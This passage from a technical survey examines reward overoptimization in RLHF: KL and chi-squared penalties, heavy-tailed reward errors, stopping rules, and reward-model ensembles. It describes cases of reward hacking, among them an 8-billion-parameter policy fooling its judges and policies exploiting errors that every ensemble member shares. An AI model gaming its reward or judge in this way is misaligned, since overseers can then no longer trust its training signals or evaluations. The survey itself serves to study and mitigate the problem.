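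The same policy also fooled a different judge, GPT-4.1, which is another OpenAI model. On a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, it won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In 2022, Gao and colleagues had assumed that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge, and warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could. Four years later, a policy with 8 billion parameters manipulated its judge, and researchers recognized the trick by reading its answers.

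## Tying the penalty to the size and shape of the reward error

Finding the best stopping point by measurement requires a second judge, which a policy can also learn to exploit. It would be better to calculate $\beta$ in advance from a known property of the reward model's errors. Researchers have worked out the consequences of three such properties: how heavy the tail of the errors is, how strongly the proxy and true rewards correlate, and the angle between those rewards. The correlation and the angle give explicit formulas. But designers have to estimate all three, and most of their evidence comes from answers that the reference policy already gives.

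### How a heavy tail defeats the KL penalty

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when reward errors are heavy-tailed.

Suppose the reference policy gives a total probability $q$ to answers that score above $t$, and training raises this to $\varepsilon$ without changing anything else. The divergence is

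$$\mathrm{KL}=\varepsilon\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{q}+(1-\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-q}.$$

The first term depends on the rarity of the answers only through a logarithm. For a power-law tail with $q=t^{-2}$, choosing $\varepsilon=1/\ln^2 t$ makes this term less than $2/\ln t$, which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. The average score rises by at least $\varepsilon t=t/\ln^2 t$, which grows without bound.

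| Threshold $t$ | New probability $\varepsilon$ | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average score, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One thousand | 2.1% | 0.19 | 21 |
| One million | 0.52% | 0.11 | 5,200 |
| One trillion | 0.13% | 0.06 | 1.3 billion |

With an exponential tail, $q=e^{-t}$, the first term of the KL divergence contains $\varepsilon t$, so the divergence grows with the gain in score. The gain is then at most the divergence plus 0.69. At $t=1{,}000$, the same move produces a divergence of 20.9 nats instead of 0.19.

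Kwa and colleagues prove the first result for every heavy-tailed distribution and extend it to language models that write one token at a time. They also prove that when the tail is light, limiting KL divergence limits the average score. If the extreme scores come from errors, the policy in the table has no more true value than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

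### What the tail implies for β

The highest possible value of the KL-penalized objective is $\beta\ln Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ under the reference policy. If $Z$ is infinite, the penalty doesn't limit how far the policy can raise its score. Whether $Z$ is finite depends on how quickly the upper tail of $\hat r$ falls off under the reference policy.

| Tail of the scores | Chance of a score above $t$ | $\beta$ that keeps the optimum finite |
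| --- | --- | --- |
| Power law | $t^{-k}$ | None |
| Exponential with scale $s$ | $e^{-t/s}$ | Any $\beta$ above $s$ |
| Normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ | roughly $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$ | Any $\beta$ above 0 |

So a known tail can give a minimum for $\beta$, at least in the exponential case. This minimum is weak because at $\beta=1.1s$ the best policy's average score is 11 times the reference policy's. A real language model has finitely many answers of limited length, so $Z$ is always finite, but a score can follow a power law far enough into its tail for the problem to appear.

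A cap on the KL divergence may not help either. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that can improve its answers, exploit errors more often, or exploit larger errors. Each of these uses some of the allowed divergence, but if the error has a heavy tail, exploiting rare, enormous errors raises the score most per nat. They think the optimizer would then sacrifice quality to exploit those errors. Bounding the score removes the infinite rewards, but it can distort the objective. For example, clipping a trading system's rewards removes its incentive to avoid huge losses.

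With light tails the outlook is better if the error is also independent of the true value. The score is the true value $V$ plus the error $X$, and the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{(V+X)/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$. Independence lets the two factors act separately, so lowering $\beta$ always favors answers with higher $V$. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true value then grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, provided $V$ has no upper limit. (Strictly, the tails must be lighter than exponential, or small values of $\beta$ have no best policy.)

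Independence is a strong assumption, but weaker versions of it are not enough. Suppose $V$ is standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error then averages zero at every value of $V$, but nearly all the answers with extreme scores come from the noisy middle group, so selecting for higher scores never finds the excellent answers. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true value as 0, but it is actually 1, because the better answers in the middle group still pass a high threshold more often. This correction doesn't change their conclusion.

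### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 random token sequences, and Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The Llama sample matters more because training doesn't start from a policy that writes random tokens.

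They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model, the same as picking the best of 1.7 million answers. Using the sequence that often would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but not against ordinary overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think the decline in Gao and colleagues' gold scores came from errors that depend on quality. If so, a light tail isn't enough to make a small $\beta$ safe.

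### Correlation and χ² divergence

Other divergences penalize rare answers more than KL does. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. Any fixed limit on this divergence also limits the rise in score for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones, but not power laws.

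The *χ² divergence* works similarly:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\bigl(\pi(y)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\bigr)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

If training makes a model always give an answer that it originally gave 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats and the χ² divergence is 99. For an answer it originally gave one time in a million, they are 13.8 nats and about a million. The move in the first table with a KL divergence of 0.11 nats has a χ² divergence of about 27 million.

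Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this divergence to derive a penalty from a single measurable number. They start from the observation that designers usually pick a proxy because it tracks the true objective in ordinary behavior. In a traffic simulation, for instance, a higher average speed normally means shorter commutes. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy, and measure both in standard deviations under that policy. Then for any policy that gives only answers the reference policy could also give,

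$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Bigl(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\Bigr).$$

The proof starts with the standardized proxy reward minus $r$ times the standardized true reward. Under the reference policy, this difference has a mean of zero and a variance of $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can't move the mean of the difference by more than its standard deviation under the reference policy times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives the bound.

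The penalty per unit of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is therefore $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so there is nothing left to tune once $r$ is known. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which has a χ² divergence of $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, shows how strict this penalty is. The table is calculated for normally distributed proxy scores and, in the second column, normally distributed true rewards as well.

| Correlation $r$ | Pairs the proxy ranks correctly | Price | Highest guaranteed true gain | Largest $n$ with any guarantee |
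| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.14 | 1.57, at $n\approx60$ | about 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.44 | 0.71, at $n\approx10$ | 57 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.45, at $n=5$ | 21 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.87 | 0.14, at $n=3$ | 5 |

One of the judges that Raychev and colleagues trained agreed with their gold judge on 79% of pairs, which corresponds to $r\approx0.8$. The guarantee for such a judge ends at 21 draws. If the proxy and true rewards were jointly normal, ten draws at $r=0.9$ would gain 1.38 standard deviations, about twice the guaranteed 0.71. The guarantee is lower because it allows for every possible error with that correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct problems in which a better policy exists but the guarantee never rises above zero.

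*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy directly against the least favorable reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. This resembles a robust Markov decision process with an uncertainty set of rewards instead of transitions. The correlation $r$ replaces the radius $\psi$, and designers still have to choose its value.

### Experiments with χ² and KL penalties

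In sequential problems, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the *occupancy measure*, the share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action. Small changes in actions can add up. If a controller gives a simulated diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time than the reference policy would, its actions stay close to that policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a class of penalties on action probabilities, including KL, can't guarantee that true reward won't fall. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

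They tested the penalties in five settings. In the language-model setting, a reward model with 70 million parameters was the proxy and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
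| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −10.2 | −10.7 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Small grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.62 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In the pandemic and glucose settings, nearly all the improvement came from penalizing occupancy, and KL did about as well as χ². χ² outperformed KL by a wide margin only in the grid world.

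For the language model, χ² had a clearer advantage because its coefficient could be set less precisely. The χ² penalty beat the reference policy at every coefficient tried from 0.0008 to 0.08, a hundredfold range, while the KL penalty did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. Even at the best KL coefficient, one of the five runs ended in reward hacking, and its answers won only 12% of comparisons with the starting model's.

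Laidlaw and colleagues found these coefficients by trying several, so the experiments don't test whether calculating them from $r$ works. In all four settings without a language model, the best χ² coefficient was 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation, which is what the formula gives for $r=0.98$. For the language model, the best coefficient was 0.001 times the standard deviation, which the formula would give only for an almost perfect proxy. The language model comparison is rough, because they penalized χ² itself instead of its square root, but it suggests that the calculated penalty would have been much too strong.

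### Stopping at a safe angle

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping point instead of a penalty. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a reward function is a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair, and so is a policy's occupancy measure. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the policy's average reward. Each reward function is therefore a direction in the space of policies, and the angle $\theta$ between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way.

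Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if $\theta$ is below 90°. But the possible policies fill a region with flat sides, and when the policy reaches a side, it must turn to follow it. After this turn or any later one, the true reward may fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

The rule is to stop before the first step on which

$$\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\text{distance moved}}\;<\;\sin\theta\times(\text{largest possible gain per unit of distance}).$$

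Up to that point, no true reward within angle $\theta$ of the proxy can have fallen on any step. At $\theta=26°$ training stops when the proxy rises at less than 44% of its maximum rate, and at $\theta=60°$ when it rises at less than 87%. These thresholds match Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty coefficients for $r=0.9$ and $r=0.5$, because a correlation is the cosine of an angle and $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is its sine. But when measuring distance, Laidlaw and colleagues weight each state-action pair by how often the reference policy visits it, while Karwowski and colleagues count all pairs equally.

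Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on about 30,000 combinations of small problems and proxies. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of problem. The loss was smallest in randomly generated problems, where half the runs lost about 0.1% or less, and largest in a grid world where the agent can slip off a cliff. Most of this caution was unnecessary, since in four cases out of five the true reward would not have fallen anyway. The researchers recommend the method mainly where avoiding overoptimization is essential.

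### Estimating the tail, the correlation and the angle

The tail is the hardest of these quantities to check by sampling. The first row of the power-law example depends on answers with a probability of one in a million, and a sample of 30,000 answers has a 97% chance of containing none of them. Kwa and colleagues' direct search reaches further than sampling, but they note it covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. They also measured the tail of the scores, which only suggests what the tail of the errors is like.

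Correlation is easier to establish because the theorem needs it only under the reference policy, where designers can collect as many judgements as their budget allows. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a reward model's mean squared error under that policy is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward, the correlation $r$ is at least 0.9. The χ² term accounts for how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy.

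Rare disasters can still make the estimated correlation too high. Suppose a sample gives $r=0.99$ but misses a one-in-a-million answer that is 1,000 standard deviations worse than average and that the proxy rates as ordinary. That answer alone doubles the variance of the true reward, so the real correlation is 0.70 and the correct penalty coefficient is 0.71 instead of 0.14. This mistake does less harm than a wrong guess about the tail would under a KL penalty, because χ² very heavily penalizes moving much probability to such an answer.

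The angle requires the most knowledge, since it gives full weight to situations that the reference policy never reaches. Karwowski and colleagues suggest inferring it from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. Overestimating the angle reduces reward but keeps the guarantee. If the estimate is too small, the policy may in the worst case do as badly as one trained without a stopping rule.

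### Preference training on data of unknown origin

The χ² penalty also requires designers to know which policy to measure the divergence from. They often don't in *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a policy on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats $\beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ as the score of answer $y$ and adjusts the policy until these scores fit the comparisons. A version called χ²PO adds a χ² penalty, and its guarantee assumes that the reference policy wrote the answers. But in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, the answers come from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't see.

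*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents PEPO, a method that doesn't need those probabilities. It uses disagreement between policies as a substitute for the unknown error. PEPO splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains one policy on each. After applying a correction to each policy, it gives every answer the lowest probability that any policy assigns to it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Leaving out the correction, suppose three policies give answer A probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, and answer B probabilities of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. A has the higher average, but its lowest probability is 0.05 and B's is 0.2, so B becomes four times as likely as A.

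For problems with finitely many prompts and answers, Barla and colleagues prove that the shortfall relative to any other policy $\pi^*$ is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\bigl(1+\chi^2(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{data}})\bigr)\,e^{R}\,|X|\,|A|^2}{N}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the unknown source of the answers, $R$ the largest possible reward, $N$ the number of comparisons, and $|X|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of prompts and answers. The χ² divergence still determines how good the guarantee is, but the designers don't have to calculate it. For a real language model the number of possible answers is so large that the bound is empty.

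The theory also gives an ensemble size, $L=\tfrac72\ln(|X||A|^2/\delta)$ rounded up, which is 27 for one prompt with ten answers and $\delta=0.05$. In practice, two or three policies were enough, and using more made the results worse for the two 7-billion-parameter models because each policy had less data.

On UltraFeedback, the win rate of ordinary DPO against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped. PEPO's rose and leveled off once $L$ was large enough. At their best points, PEPO won 76% of comparisons and χ²PO won 71% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With a Mistral model, they won 87% and 83%. These experiments used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also holds for every value of $\beta$, so it doesn't help choose one.

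## Penalizing disagreement among reward models

PEPO lowers the probability of an answer if any of several separately trained policies considers it unlikely. Designers more often apply this idea to the score, by training several reward models and marking an answer down when the models disagree about it. In experiments this has reduced overoptimization and sometimes eliminated it. But it can't correct mistakes that all the models make, and policies often learn to exploit them.

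### Why one KL coefficient isn't enough

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, with the same $\beta$ for every answer. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and get the same score, they stay equally likely under the best policy, even if the reward model learned from thousands of answers like the first and none like the second. Raising $\beta$ weakens the reward's effect on both equally. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the KL penalty doesn't directly address the reward model's errors, and that designers want the policy to move away from the reference policy wherever they are confident of an improvement.

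With several reward models, the discount can vary by answer. If the models agree on the first answer but their scores for the second have a variance of 1, subtracting half the variance lowers the second score from 2 to 1.5. At $\beta=0.5$, the second answer becomes 37% as likely as the first.

Penalizing disagreement helps only if the uncertainty differs between answers, because an equal deduction from every score leaves the policy unchanged. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a larger benefit when the variances differ more. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) gives an example with three options and a starting policy that picks among them at random. A policy optimized ignoring variance has a 39% chance of doing worse than the starting policy. Taking the variances into account reduces this chance to 0.15%.

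### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ that $k$ reward models give an answer:

- the mean, $\bar r=\frac1k\sum_i r_i$
- the minimum, $\min_i r_i$
- the mean minus a variance penalty, $\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2$

Suppose five models score answer A at 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all five score answer B at 1. A ranks higher by mean score, 2 to 1, but B ranks higher by minimum score, 1 to −2. The variance of A's scores is 4, so a variance penalty with $\lambda=0.5$ lowers A to 0 and leaves B at 1. B ranks higher whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.25.

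The minimum rule uses the lowest score in the ensemble, so it has no coefficient to tune. It protects against an overrated answer as long as one model scores that answer correctly, but a single low score can also rule out a good answer. Adding models makes the rule more pessimistic, since the lowest of ten scores is usually lower than the lowest of five.

The coefficient $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so $\lambda$ has to be halved to keep the same ranking.

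### Results against a gold model

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some experiments they made 25% of the preference labels wrong, because human annotators disagree at roughly that rate.

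The proxies had 44 million parameters, and best-of-$n$ sampling used up to 12,500 draws. Compared with a single proxy, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% when the labels were correct and about 75% when they were noisy. Among the ensemble rules, only the mean overoptimized, and only with noisy labels.

In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with $\beta=0.01$ eliminated it without notably lowering the gold score. With a single proxy, eliminating it required $\beta=0.2$, which lowered the final score considerably. An ensemble can therefore replace much of the KL penalty.

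It is less clear how much of the gain comes from pessimism and how much from averaging. The table shows how often each rule's final policy beat policies optimized against a single proxy, according to the gold model, with noisy labels and $\lambda=0.5$.

| Proxy size | Method | Mean | Variance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 million | Best-of-$n$ | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | Reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
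| 1.3 billion | Best-of-$n$ | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Averaging accounts for most of the gain in best-of-$n$ sampling, but the variance penalty adds more in reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that training against the mean moves the policy toward answers on which the proxies disagree. With noisy labels, the variance among the 44-million-parameter proxies grew to about 2.5 times its starting value under the mean rule, but by only about 20% under a variance penalty with $\lambda=0.1$.

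Coste and colleagues used $\lambda=0.5$ for best-of-$n$ sampling because it gave the best gold scores. Designers without a gold model can't choose $\lambda$ this way, but that may not matter much, since most reasonable values in the sweep worked well. The sweep covered only one dataset and one family of models, though, and a different reward scale would need a different range of $\lambda$.

### Errors that every model shares

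Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and built more varied ensembles. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet two reward models made from different language models gave the top score to different answers, out of the same 16, more than half the time.

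In a summarization task with best-of-$n$ sampling, summaries chosen with a single reward model of the largest size beat the reference policy's in 85.3% of comparisons on average. Averaging the scores of five reward models built on the same language model raised this to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of five built on different language models raised it to 90%. Averaging usually did at least as well as more pessimistic ways of combining the scores.

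The varied ensembles also reduced reward hacking in reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was general quality. When the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. The individual reward models mostly led to the same habits, so the ensemble had little disagreement to penalize.

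The proposed explanation is that ensembles of reward models estimate uncertainty well near their training examples but underestimate it far from them. Training the policy can move it to answers where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as a formula. Suppose each of $J$ models has an error $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all of them and the $u_j$ are independent, with equal variance. Then

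$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Error that all the models share doesn't appear in their disagreement. Take five models whose errors each have a variance of 1. If half of that variance is shared, the mean's error has a variance of 0.6 and the disagreement is 0.4. If 90% is shared, the error variance is 0.92 and the disagreement is only 0.08. The second ensemble is less accurate, even though its models disagree less. Adding models doesn't help much, because the variance of the mean's error can't fall below the shared part. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

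Designers also cannot detect a shared error from the scores. If every model gives longer answers higher scores, either longer answers are better or every model is wrong, and the scores are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so finding the shared error requires an outside measure of quality or a further assumption.

Using models from different developers might reduce the errors they share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged judgements of solutions to math problems by evaluators from four model families. Accuracy improved at first and then declined, while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The experiment used only the mean, and a more pessimistic rule might have delayed the decline.

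In Afrin and Shihab's own comparison, no rule clearly beat the mean. Each rule used five judges to choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 math problems. The mean picked a correct attempt for 10.0% of the problems, and the minimum and an uncertainty penalty each did so for 10.8%, which is one more problem. Only about 37% of the problems had a correct attempt among the 32, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

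### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. Let $p$ be the designers' distribution for the unknown reward $r$ of a particular answer. With an ensemble, $p$ gives each model's score equal probability. An adversary may replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ per nat of divergence from $p$. The answer's effective score is the result of the adversary's best choice:

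$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Bigl(\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,p)\Bigr).$$

The solution follows the derivation of the best policy under a KL penalty, with the signs reversed. Define

$$Q^*(r)=\frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{C},\qquad C=\mathbb E_p\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr].$$

The adversary's objective then becomes

$$-\beta\ln C+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,Q^*).$$

This is lowest at $Q=Q^*$, so

$$\tilde r=-\beta\ln\mathbb E_p\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr].$$

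When $\beta$ is very large, changing the distribution costs too much. Then $e^{-r/\beta}$ is close to $1-r/\beta$, and the formula reduces to the mean. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the lowest score dominates the average inside the logarithm, and the formula reduces to the minimum. If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result is exactly

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

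which is the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. For other distributions this is an approximation that works when $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of the scores.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −2. The mean is 1.2, and the variance is 2.84 if we divide by nine instead of ten, as Hahami and colleagues do.

| $\beta$ | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Exact effective score | Variance approximation |
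| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 27% | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | nearly 100% | −1.60 | −4.49 |

At $\beta=1$ the approximation is too lenient, because it ignores that the dissenting scores are all low. At $\beta=0.25$ it is far too harsh, since it gives −4.49, which is lower than any model's score. The approximation falls below the lowest score whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.44, which the exact formula can never do.

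The formula doesn't show that pessimism is right, because the direction of the correction depends on whether designers assume an adversary. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic counterpart, $\beta\ln\mathbb E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, by averaging over the uncertain reward in a Bayesian model with no adversary. Uncertainty then raises the score, to 1.78 in the example at $\beta=1$.

### The two roles of β

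A small $\beta$ means more pessimism about the reward in this formula, because the adversary is penalized only lightly for changing the distribution, but less pessimism in the policy's objective, because the policy can move far from the reference policy. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for both, which they describe as a simplification. The adversary could have its own penalty coefficient, $c\beta$, which would give $\lambda=1/(2c\beta)$ and require designers to choose $c$.

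Lowering $\beta$ normally makes the policy pursue high scores more aggressively, but when one number is used for both, lowering it can make the policy favor certainty instead. Suppose answer A has a mean score of 2 and a variance of 1, while answer B certainly scores 1. At $\beta=1$ the effective scores are 1.5 for A and 1 for B, so training favors A. At $\beta=0.25$ they are 0 and 1, so training favors B by a factor of $e^{4}$, or about 55.

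The formula also gives very different values from those that worked in practice. For a KL coefficient of 0.01, it recommends $\lambda=50$, a hundred times the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used with that coefficient. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen $\lambda$ may compensate for poorly calibrated uncertainty. They trained no policies with their formula, so it is also possible that the two penalty rates the formula treats as equal shouldn't be.

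### Calibrating the uncertainty

Any rule designers use is only as good as the distribution $p$. A variance estimated from $K$ independent normal draws has a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is 71% for five models and 47% for ten. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 models. Estimates of the distribution's finer shape from five models are even less reliable, so Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance approximation as the default for small ensembles.

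These errors bring back the optimizer's curse. With five models, about 9% of answers have an estimated variance less than a quarter of the true one. An optimizer that searches thousands of answers will favor those answers because the models agree on them by chance.

Some apparent disagreement is also meaningless. Preference data determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so two models can agree on every comparison even if one scores every answer to a prompt 3 points higher. These offsets inflate the variance and make the minimum arbitrary. Eisenstein and colleagues remove them by adding a small training term that pulls the total score of each pair of answers toward zero.

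*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including two kinds of ensemble and a Bayesian method that needs only one model. No method was best throughout, and the choice of method mattered less than the size of the underlying language model and whether it had already been trained to judge answers. The gains diminished as models got larger, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

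They measured calibration on a fixed benchmark and deliberately left out policy training. A method could be well calibrated on the benchmark and still be overconfident about the unusual answers a policy learns to write.

The training data are also part of the problem, because a standard preference label records which answer won but not by how much, so a 51% preference looks the same as a 99% one. Hahami and colleagues suggest collecting degrees of confidence instead, which AI judges can supply easily, and training with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities.

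### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measures uncertainty without an ensemble. Its method, caution, trains a small network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for ordinary answers. These answers are ones the language model wrote to training problems, and they need no labels. The network's prediction error is small for familiar kinds of answers and tends to be large for unusual ones. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the method subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score.

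They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training the small network only on grade-school math problems. The table shows accuracy with 512 draws.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grade-school math | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder math | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| General reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On grade-school math, the reward model alone had peaked at 79.3% with fewer draws, so the penalty raised accuracy above that peak as well as preventing the decline. On the other two tests, the best method ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar answer. The pessimism level for those tests should have been as high as possible, because the reward model's preferences did more harm than good.

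Part of the gain comes from formatting. In Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model gave higher scores to long answers that ignored the required format. With the penalty, answers that followed the format scored higher. A task without a fixed format might benefit less.

Caution doesn't depend on disagreement, so it can in principle catch some errors that a whole ensemble shares, but only in answers that look unusual. Lists already made up about 8% of the answers in Eisenstein and colleagues' preference data, so a network trained on similar answers would probably not flag them as unusual.

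A network that better predicts the reward model's features isn't necessarily better at detecting unusual answers. The most elaborate networks predicted these features best but gave slightly lower accuracy, probably because they could also predict the features of unusual answers. Predicting the features of a random network instead, a common technique in reinforcement learning, helped much less.

Yu and colleagues put scores and errors on the same scale, then set the strength of the penalty with a coefficient $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Their formula subtracts $\lambda$ times the error, but they also describe $\lambda=1$ as using the penalty alone, so in practice $\lambda$ seems to be the penalty's share of the total weight. On grade-school math, accuracy at 512 draws rose from 71.2% at $\lambda=0$ to 76.0% at 0.4 and 81.0% at 0.8, then fell to 79.8% at 1. They recommend values between 0.6 and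 0.8, a range they found by checking the chosen answers against the correct ones. They expect the best value to depend on the task and on how reliable the reward model is.

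## The KL penalty when answers can be checked automatically

When a program can check the answers, designers don't need a reward model, and many set $\beta$ close to zero or drop the KL penalty. They mostly justify this by argument, and the few published experiments give mixed results. A small $\beta$ leaves the policy free to improve but doesn't stop it from overfitting its training problems or exploiting errors in the checker.

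### Rewards from a program

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the policy answers problems whose solutions a program can check. The program compares the final answer with the known one for mathematics, and runs a set of tests for code. The reward is typically 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one.

The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each problem, the policy generates a group of answers, often 16. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the correct ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely. The training objective also subtracts a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$.

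One argument for little pessimism is that a rule that compares final answers produces a reward with much less error than a neural reward model does, so $\beta$ can be smaller. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, explains that the company avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because policies tend to exploit them in large-scale training.

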